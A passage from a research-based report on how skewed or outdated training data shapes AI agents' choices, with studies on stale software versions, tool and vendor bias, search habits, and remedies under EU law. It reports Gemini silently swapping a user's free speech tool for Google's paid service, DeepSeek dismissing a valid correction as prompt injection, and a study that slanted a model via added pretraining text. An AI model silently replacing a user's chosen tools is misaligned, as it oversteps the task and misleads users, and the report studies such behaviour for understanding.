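They repeated all the tasks with this check installed. Opus wrote a stale version in 42 runs and ended on the latest release in 39 of them (93%). DeepSeek wrote a stale version in 54 runs and ended on the latest release in 52 (96%). Two of Opus's three failures involved a part of the file that the program could not read, and in the third Opus deliberately chose an older version. DeepSeek rejected the correction in both of its failures. The check would also block justified choices, such as the old Kotlin release.

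### Why an agent picks one tool, provider or product

An agent that needs a weather forecast may have five services to choose from. If it keeps choosing the same one, its training data may have favoured that service, but the service may also have a clearer description or come first in the list. Testing each of these explanations requires a different experiment.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, assembled ten groups of five interchangeable online tools and gave seven models 100 requests for each group. They repeated every request five times and rotated the list, so that each tool came first once. They measured bias as

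bias = ½ × (|P₁ − 1/K| + |P₂ − 1/K| + … + |P_K − 1/K|)

where K is the number of tools and each P is one tool's share of the choices. If one of five tools gets 60% of the choices and the others get 10% each, the bias is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4, so 40% of the choices would have to change to make the shares equal. The same formula, applied to places in the list, measures position bias.

Averaged over the ten groups, bias towards particular tools ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 across the models, and bias towards particular positions in the list ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the weakest tool bias and the strongest position bias. This fits a wider pattern in which position mattered most when no tool stood out.

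The wording of the tools' descriptions also had a large effect. Replacing the descriptions of the tools and their inputs with random text moved about 45% of Gemini's choices to other tools. Scrambling only the names had a smaller and less consistent effect.

The name of a single field can affect which of two otherwise identical tools a model chooses. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, offered five current models pairs of email tools that did the same thing. When one tool's address field was named "recipient_id" instead of "to", the models chose that tool 1 to 10% of the time. When the field was named "receiver", they chose it 35 to 51% of the time. The models may have avoided "recipient_id" because it suggests an account number. They didn't need to know anything about the tools from training, but they did need to have learned what such names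 usually mean.

To test the effect of training data, Blankenstein and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B extra pretraining on about 3.5 million tokens filled with descriptions of one language-detection tool. The tool's share of the model's choices rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the extra training, and to 12.8% by the end. Repeated exposure therefore increased the model's preference for the tool, but its share stayed below the 20% expected from an even split among five tools. By the study's own measure, the choices probably became more balanced. The experiment covers one small model and one tool. As in Waight and colleagues' test with state media, the added text came at the end of pretraining, which may have strengthened its effect.

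Models from five developers tended to favour the same tools. Similar training data could explain this, but so could the tool descriptions, which were the same for every model.

Models also favour some companies over others when they write code. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models for code in 30 situations that need an outside service, such as speech recognition. It measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when every provider gets equal use and approaches 1 when one provider gets nearly all of it. The median was 0.80, roughly the value for ten providers when one gets 91% of the uses and the others get 1% each. For speech recognition, 98.6% of DeepSeek-V2.5's answers used Google.

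The models sometimes replaced a service that the user had already chosen. One of the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a bug in a program that used Dragonfly, a free speech-recognition tool. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google's paid service, while GPT-3.5 only fixed the bug. The models made such replacements in 2% of about 571,000 responses to requests that included code. In a test with human participants, 87% accepted the code without noticing the change.

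Zhang and colleagues could not examine the training data, so they compared the models' choices with market shares. Amazon had 32% of the cloud market and appeared in more than 30% of the models' code for cloud hosting. Microsoft's Azure had 23% of the market but appeared in only 2% of the code. The researchers conclude that how the data was processed and how the models were trained must matter too. But market share measures sales, and a company can be a large customer of Azure without publishing any code. The training data could therefore contain far less about Azure than its sales suggest.

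The best evidence on purchases concerns how the shop page affects an agent's choices. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), three models shopped on a mock website that showed eight products in two rows. The researchers randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges. The table shows how often a model would choose a product after such changes if it otherwise chose that product 10% of the time.

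| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

Position had effects of a similar size. Claude was about five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top one. A model update could therefore change a seller's sales even if the product stayed the same.

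Allouah and colleagues assigned these features at random, so the features must have caused the differences. The experiment does not show why the models respond to them, and a preference for "Overall Pick" badges could also come from training text. It also does not separate a learned preference for a brand from the effect of the product's title or picture. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials and found that ratings, prices and persuasive nudges affected agents far more than they affected people.

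### How small errors add up

A default that is usually right can still cause trouble when a task involves many defaults. If an agent makes n independent choices and each is wrong with probability p, then

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent makes 20 choices and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 50 choices it is 92%. To keep that chance at 5% across 20 choices, each choice could be wrong only about one time in 390.

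The formula no longer holds when errors share a cause. An agent that assumes the café is in the United States may get the currency, date format, tax rate and phone format wrong together. In the extreme case, 95% of tasks have no errors and the other 5% have all 20 defaults wrong. If the defaults instead fall into four independent groups of five, each entirely right or entirely wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The average is one error per task in every case, so shared causes concentrate the same number of errors in fewer tasks.

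Errors can also spread because agents copy what is already in a project. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on six choices between equally valid ways of writing code, such as storing an ID as a number or as text. In a project with no relevant examples, all four agents preferred the same option for each choice. When the existing code consistently used the other option, they followed it in 359 of 360 trials. Their instructions were to follow the project's conventions, which partly explains this result. Still, if an agent's first file contains a bad default, later files are likely to repeat it.

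The location of the example also matters. When code for the same feature used one option and code for a neighbouring feature used the other, the agents followed the neighbouring code only 4% of the time. A mistake may therefore spread through one part of a program without affecting the rest.

The 5% in the calculation should be the rate of errors that remain after the agent has tested its work. If a package won't install, the agent sees an error message and can try another. In the Java 7 task, DeepSeek built the project with older and older releases of Kotlin until one worked. But tests like these would miss an outdated minimum wage in a contract, because it doesn't cause an error message.

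### Does being able to check make training data matter less?

The npm and PyPI results support the view that outdated or one-sided training data hardly matters for agents when a tool supplies current information automatically. Otherwise, the agent has to notice that it needs to check, find a good source and use what it finds instead of what it remembers.

An agent can be fairly reliable at each step of correcting an error and still leave many errors uncorrected. In an invented example, an agent notices 80% of its errors, finds the right source for 90% of those, and accepts the correction 95% of the time. It therefore corrects about 68% of its errors (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95). If it started with a 5% error rate per choice, that rate falls to about 1.6%, and the chance of at least one error in a task with 20 independent choices falls from 64% to 27%.

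Models differ greatly in how readily they search the web. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,000 prompts. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Developers' instructions explain part of such differences. An older OpenAI model, o4-mini, searched for 634 prompts with its own instructions and 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat.

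The wording of a question can affect whether a model searches. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested models on news that appeared after their training cutoffs. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 98 to 99% of questions with a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", but on only 77 to 82% of the others. Mistral Small searched on 34% of questions with a time cue and 2% of those without. The study is small, and the two groups of questions may differ in other ways. A request to draft a cleaner's contract contains no such cue, so a model may not look up the current minimum wage, which changes regularly.

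A model may also fail to act on information it has. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models with a calculator and a search tool. They counted a tool as necessary if the model got a question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. Llama 3.2 3B needed the calculator for 2,085 of 4,000 arithmetic problems but did not use it for 1,559 of those. A model's internal activity often predicted whether it needed a tool, and most mismatches between need and use arose between that internal signal and the decision to use the tool.

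This kind of signal may be weaker for outdated facts, because a model that has mostly seen the old wage can give it every time without any sign of uncertainty.

Agents could search every time, but searching takes time and money, and they often have a limited number of steps. *AdaSearch* (2025) found that Search-R1, a model trained to search, searched every time, even for questions it could answer from memory. *Experience Rot* (2026) describes an experiment by Nakayashiki in which agents inherited notes that contained an outdated rule. The agents rarely consulted the original record when they could use only two of six actions for checking, but did so in 88.7% of cases when they could use four.

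Searching also helps only if it finds better information than the model remembers. Amani and colleagues compared each model's answers with and without search, using the prompts for which that model had chosen to search. With search, GPT-5.3-chat's average score for factual accuracy rose from 2.81 to 3.50 out of 5, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell slightly, from 3.41 to 3.29. Each model's search service also tended to return pages from certain sites, so a search can replace the slant of the training data with another one. The German tests showed that web searches for old statutes tend to return the current law.

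Finally, the agent has to accept a correct source that contradicts its memory. DeepSeek did not always do this when the blocking program suggested releases newer than its training data. In 11 runs, it treated the suggestion as a possible *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. In one run it reasoned that "v7 doesn't exist", although version 7 was the current release. It sometimes accepted the suggestion after checking the official records.

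Opus accepted the same kind of message without suspicion. Claude Code labels it as coming from a check the user installed and instructs the model to treat it like a message from the user. OpenCode showed DeepSeek only an error from the file-writing tool that didn't indicate who had written the advice. The difference may therefore be due as much to the surrounding software as to the models.

DeepSeek's caution was reasonable, since some sources are wrong or malicious. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a model that remembered an identifier correctly, but a search returned the wrong one and the agent used it in its calculation. Trusting the source caused this error, though it would have corrected DeepSeek's version numbers. To tell such cases apart, an agent needs to know who published the information and when.

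## Remedies and what each has been shown to fix

When coding agents wrote outdated version numbers, a program that checked them against the official registry led to more than 90% being corrected. This worked because the registry lists the current versions. No comparable registry exists for the gender of a cook in a story or the customs of a small country, so correcting bias in those areas requires changing the model or its instructions.

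### Changing the training text

In theory, adding text about thinly covered subjects can greatly improve accuracy on them while barely reducing it elsewhere. In Kandpal and colleagues' trivia tests, accuracy rose about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents. Suppose a developer drops 90 of the 10,000 documents about a well-known fact and adds 90 about a fact that has only ten. If the same relation holds, accuracy on the rare fact rises by ten points, and accuracy on the well-known one falls by 10 × log₁₀(10,000 ÷ 9,910), or about 0.04 points. This is an extrapolation, because Kandpal and colleagues deleted documents but never added any about rare facts.

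Finding the 90 documents is the hard part. Translating English pages won't supply local facts that those pages lack. *MSQA* (2026), a test of cultural knowledge with questions written in each language, recommends text from local sources about a region's history, institutions and customs. Loosening a quality filter is easier because the text already exists, but whether this helps the people whose writing the filter discards is largely untested.

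Historical skew needs a different remedy, because the corpus already contains the right statement. In the earlier example of a replaced treatment, the corpus had 5,000 documents for the new treatment after five years and 10,500 for the old one, 500 of which were written after the change. If the developer trained three times on every document written since the change, the counts would become 15,000 for the new treatment and 11,500 for the old one, and the new treatment's share would rise from 32% to 57%.

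Weighting documents by date requires reliable dates, which were not always available for the 1913 language model. Giving new documents extra weight could also worsen recency bias. Labelling every document with its date might avoid that problem, but only if the model learns to use the labels.

Developers can also resume pretraining on newer or more local text, which researchers call *continued pretraining*. Waight and colleagues shifted Llama 2's answers about China with only 6,400 articles. Their experiment introduced a slant, but the same method could teach a model about Kenyan employment law.

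The choice of text matters more than its collection date, because new web crawls contain a lot of old text, as RedPajama's early effective cutoff showed. New text also introduces its own skew. UlizaLlama3 was trained further on conversations with expectant and new mothers, which may be why it leaned towards female characters.

### Teaching a model what has changed

A developer can also correct a finished model on particular points. Huang and colleagues trained a small model on contrasts between cancer recommendations, then compared their method with retrieval and with *knowledge editing*, which tries to change a model's answers on one narrow subject without affecting the rest. They also gave each version a general clinical test based on the kind of questions clinicians ask chatbots.

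| Update to Qwen3-4B | Cancer staging accuracy | General clinical score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 0.247 |
| Contrast training, best format | 64.8% | 0.263 |
| Retrieval, two versions | 59.6% and 60.0% | 0.177 and 0.195 |
| Knowledge editing, two versions | 63.8% and 57.9% | 0.099 and 0.087 |

On cancer, one form of editing came close to matching contrast training, but it cut the model's general score by more than half. Contrast training lowered the general score only slightly, and in only two of its four formats. It also raised the staging accuracy of a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 58.0% to 65.2%. For comparison, GPT-5.4 scored 65.1% without any update, and its general score was 0.538.

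Retrieval's poor result may not apply elsewhere. Extra documents may easily distract a model with only 4 billion parameters, whereas date-filtered retrieval more than doubled larger models' correct outcomes on recent German law.

Contrast training uses a small model, but preparing the training questions takes work. The researchers built them from 2,530 clinical cases, and clinicians reviewed samples after each round of writing until 94.8% passed. New questions will be needed when the guidelines next change.

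### Instructions and edits inside the model

Instructions take little effort to add, but only some work. A short reminder to check dates helped several models with Chinese cases that fall under the old law. Telling models to avoid software versions with known flaws hardly helped, and asking for balanced representation in stories led most models to overrepresent women.

An instruction can only help a model use what it has already learned, which may be why the date reminder worked and the security warning didn't. An instruction may also fail when the model doesn't connect it to the decision at hand. This may have happened in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, where models discriminated despite being told not to.

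Karvonen and Marks had more success with an edit to the models' internal representations. As a model reads a résumé, it represents the text as lists of numbers. The average difference between the lists for two groups, such as applicants with typically Black and typically white names, gives a direction. In simplified form, the edit is

x′ = x − ((x − m) · v) v

where x is the original list, v is the direction scaled to length 1, and m is the midpoint between the two groups. If one group averages 3 along this direction and the other averages 1, the edit sets every résumé to 2 and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. It kept the gaps in interview rates below 2.5 percentage points, even with the realistic company details.

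An employer who rents a commercial model over the internet can't make this edit, because it requires access to the model's internal numbers. The edit covers only the traits someone chose in advance, so a model with its race and gender directions neutralised could still mark down applicants for their dialect. It is also unsuitable for work that needs a model's gender associations, such as analysing old job advertisements.

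### Naming the place

If a model assumes the wrong country, the prompt can name the right one. In Tao and colleagues' tests, this brought GPT-4 and two later models closer to local values for most countries. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) reports negligible gains from several kinds of prompt meant to draw out knowledge of Indian culture.

The studies differ in ways that could explain this. Tao and colleagues measured distance on a map with only two scales, so a general shift towards traditional values would count as an improvement for many countries. Agarwal and colleagues used a similar map but added 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans disagree, and 75 questions about Indian customs and etiquette. Eleven of their 12 models also had 24 billion parameters or fewer, and small models may have less knowledge for a prompt to draw out.

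Sometimes there is no right country, and the fault is that the model keeps choosing the same one. In their review of geographic bias, Liu and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT-4o, which prefers Canada when asked to name a country. One measure they describe gives the effective number of places:

variety = 1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + …)

where each p is one place's share of the answers. If a model names Canada 90% of the time and Italy 10%, the variety is 1 ÷ (0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2 places. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would change the split to 75 and 25, and the variety to 1.6. In the research they review, variety generally rose with temperature across 297 categories of place and ten models.

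Liu and colleagues warn that raising the temperature may reduce accuracy. By the same arithmetic, a model that gives the right emergency number 90% of the time, and one wrong number otherwise, would be right only 75% of the time at the higher temperature. The higher setting is therefore much better suited to stories and travel ideas than to factual questions.

### Models built for one region

Some governments, universities and companies have built their own models instead. SEA-LION is for Southeast Asian languages, Latam-GPT is for Latin America, and Apertus comes from a Swiss public research initiative. Local teams can reach archives and native speakers that a foreign company might overlook, and they can decide which languages to prioritize.

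Whether such models know more about their region is hard to test, because a model may answer badly in Greek either from ignorance of Greece or from weak Greek. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, separated the two for about 80 models and 13 languages. They asked general questions and questions about local culture, each in English and in the local language, and fitted the results to

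chance of a correct answer = σ(θ − b)

where b is the difficulty of the question and θ is the model's ability on that kind of question in that language. They then calculated

knowledge gap = (θ local language − θ English, on local questions) − (θ local language − θ English, on general questions)

On average, models did better in English than in Chinese by 0.48 on general questions, but better in Chinese by 0.44 on questions about China, a gap of 0.92 between the two kinds of question. For Telugu and Nepali, they did better in English on both kinds, by 1.22 on general questions and 0.27 on local ones. English's advantage was still 0.95 smaller on local questions, which suggests that the models' weak grasp of Telugu and Nepali was hiding knowledge they could otherwise reach more easily in those languages.

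The gap was positive in 98% of model-language combinations. Models from the region had larger gaps than other models, by 0.70 for Chinese, 0.60 for Arabic and 0.30 for French. The amount of text available in a language did not explain the size of the gap.

This is encouraging for regional developers, but it doesn't prove that their models know more. The formula compares a model with itself, so the gap also grows if a model is worse at recalling local facts in English. Translation could also inflate the gap. The general questions were translated from English and the local ones into English, so any loss of meaning in translation would enlarge the gap through both brackets. Native speakers checked the English versions of the local questions, which should limit this effect, and it matters less when comparing models that answered the same questions.

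For most of the languages, asking in English was still at least as likely to get the right answer. With a difference of 0.27, a model that gets a local question right 50% of the time in Telugu would get it right about 57% of the time in English.

The results of a small experiment with French models in *MSQA* fit the idea that local data improves local knowledge. In the paper's broader experiments, ordinary web search did not consistently close the gaps in cultural knowledge, so *MSQA* recommends connecting models to authoritative sources in the local language.

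The evidence on values is much less favourable. Agarwal and colleagues compared six models built for India, including Sarvam-M and Krutrim-2, with six general ones. The Indian models did not match Indian values and practices any better than the general ones, and the average American survey respondent was closer to Indian values than any of them. Some of the Indian models did worse than the general models they were built from.

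The researchers also had 115 Indians write with suggestions from either an Indian model or a general one. They wrote about a favourite festival, food and public figure, and wrote an email asking a boss for a holiday. Suggestions from both models made the writing more Western or more exotic.

The finding on practices is weaker than the one on values because the tests were small. One had 46 questions about India, so a score of 70% would have a margin of error of about 13 points, large enough to hide a useful improvement. The study also covers only one country.

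The two studies are compatible if pretraining matters most. The Chinese, Emirati and French developers in Zhang and colleagues' comparison pretrained their models from scratch, whereas some of the Indian models were general models that were then trained further. Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of culturally grounded text, especially for pretraining. But a model pretrained in its home country may not reflect that country's outlook. The Chinese model Qwen2.5 72B favoured the American view of disputed events more than twice as often as the Chinese one.

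### Datasheets and public summaries

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that a dataset come with a *datasheet*, a document that answers standard questions about the dataset's purpose, whom and what it covers, how its makers collected and cleaned it, and which uses it suits. A datasheet can warn people about a skew but doesn't correct it. For example, a note that "date" meant the year a series began would have alerted the makers of the 1913 model to the later volumes in their corpus.

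The European Union now requires something similar, though much less detailed, for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers must publish a summary of their training content using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers pretraining and post-training, and asks for the latest date of the data, the languages covered, the main public datasets, and the web domains that supplied the most text (the top 10%, or fewer for small companies).

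The summary would help someone investigating staleness, because it gives the date when data collection ended. It is less useful for finding a representation gap:

- Developers report the amount of text in one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.
- They describe the languages without having to give each one's share.
- They need to describe regional or demographic characteristics of the data as a whole only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to provide.
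- Small Kenyan websites would probably fall below the cut-off for the list of domains.
- The form asks how developers removed illegal content but not how they selected text to make the model more capable, so it leaves out quality filters.

Many developers have done the minimum or less. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a survey of these summaries by the Irish research group AIAL, found 80 of them but none for another 46 models that AIAL thinks need one. AIAL has graded 64 summaries so far. Apertus got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+, and DeepSeek-V4 got a D+ for both. At least some publicly funded models therefore have a clear advantage in openness, which lets outsiders look for the source of an error instead of guessing at it from the model's answers.

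### What European law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires the summary. Article 10 of the Act separately regulates the data behind "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 10 through amendments that took effect in July 2026. It cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The table combines the dates in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* with those in the Commission's notice.

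| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Public summary, for models released since 2 August 2025 | Already in force |
| Public summary, for older models | 2 August 2027 at the latest |
| Article 10, for listed uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 10, for AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Permission to use sensitive data to test for bias | Already in force |

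The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the summary requirement since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The European Commission's *Article 10* is more demanding. It requires developers to examine their data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or rights, take steps against them, and identify gaps in the data. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. It must also reflect the geographical setting where the system will be used, as far as the system's purpose requires. The developer of a hiring tool trained on American résumés and sold in Portugal would therefore need evidence that the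 tool suits Portuguese applicants.

Many existing systems will be exempt from these duties for some time. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system for a listed use that is on the market before December 2027 is covered only if someone substantially modifies it later. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A company that builds a hiring tool on a commercial model can check its own test data but not the model's corpus. The Commission hopes the public summaries will help such companies judge how diverse the training data is, but the form's broad categories make that difficult.

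Developers can't compare how a system treats ethnic groups without knowing people's ethnicity, another obstacle that the permission to use sensitive data addresses. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, developers may use sensitive data only if other data, including invented records, would be inadequate, and they must protect it and delete it after correcting the bias. The amendments extended this permission from developers of high-risk systems to other developers and to organisations that use AI, but created no duty to test systems that aren't high-risk. Many of the tests described earlier used invented résumés or patients, so they would hardly need the permission.

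### Can any dataset represent everyone?

A common objection to rules like Article 10 is that no dataset can represent everybody. Dividing people by 200 countries, two genders, five age bands and five income levels gives 10,000 groups, many of which have written almost nothing online. Balancing a dataset on one of these attributes can also unbalance it on another.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training data to be representative "in view of the intended purpose", so the data only has to suit a stated use. A tool that ranks applicants for nursing jobs in Portugal doesn't need data about Kenyan farmers. Its developer can list the groups likely to apply, check that each has enough records, and compare error rates between them.

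This works well for a narrow tool if the records themselves are fair. In Suresh and Guttag's hiring example, adding more women to the data didn't help because the human ratings in it were biased. The approach works much less well for a general agent, which may draft a Kenyan contract and then a French tax return, because its developer can't state a single purpose for it. The developer could at least publish which countries, languages and tasks it has tested.

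### Faults and remedies

In this table, "tested" means an experiment measured the remedy's effect on the fault, and "assumed" means the case for the remedy rests mainly on reasoning.

| Fault | Remedy | Evidence | Result or main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation gap | More text on the subject | Partly tested | Deleting documents lowered accuracy, but the gain from adding rare ones is an estimate |
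| Representation gap | Regional models | Tested, mixed | Larger home-language advantage in three languages, no better fit to Indian values |
| Historical skew | Training on contrasts | Tested | Cancer staging accuracy up 7.2 points |
| Historical skew | More weight on newer documents | Assumed | Needs reliable dates and may worsen recency bias |
| Outdated software versions | Automatic registry check | Tested | Corrected 93 to 96% of stale runs, but would also block justified old versions |
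| Staleness | Date-filtered retrieval | Tested | 84 to 87% of outcomes right on recent German law, but only about half the reasoning |
| Staleness | Continued pretraining on newer text | Partly tested | Can change answers with little text, but new crawls contain much old text |
| Recency bias | Reminder to check dates | Tested, mixed | Large gains for some models, little or none for others |
| Copied error | Correcting or filtering the source | Assumed | Copies remain, and filters may remove the corrections too |
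| Wrong regional default | Naming the place | Tested, mixed | Helped for most countries in one study, negligible gains for India in another |
| Unequal treatment by race or gender | Fairness instructions | Tested | Failed with realistic hiring prompts |
| Unequal treatment by race or gender | Editing internal representations | Tested | Gaps below 2.5 points, but needs access to the model's internals |
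| Worse answers in a dialect | More dialect text in training | Assumed | Scarce text is a likely cause but not a proven one |
| Any skew in the corpus | Datasheets and public summaries | Assumed | Can reveal a skew but not remove it |
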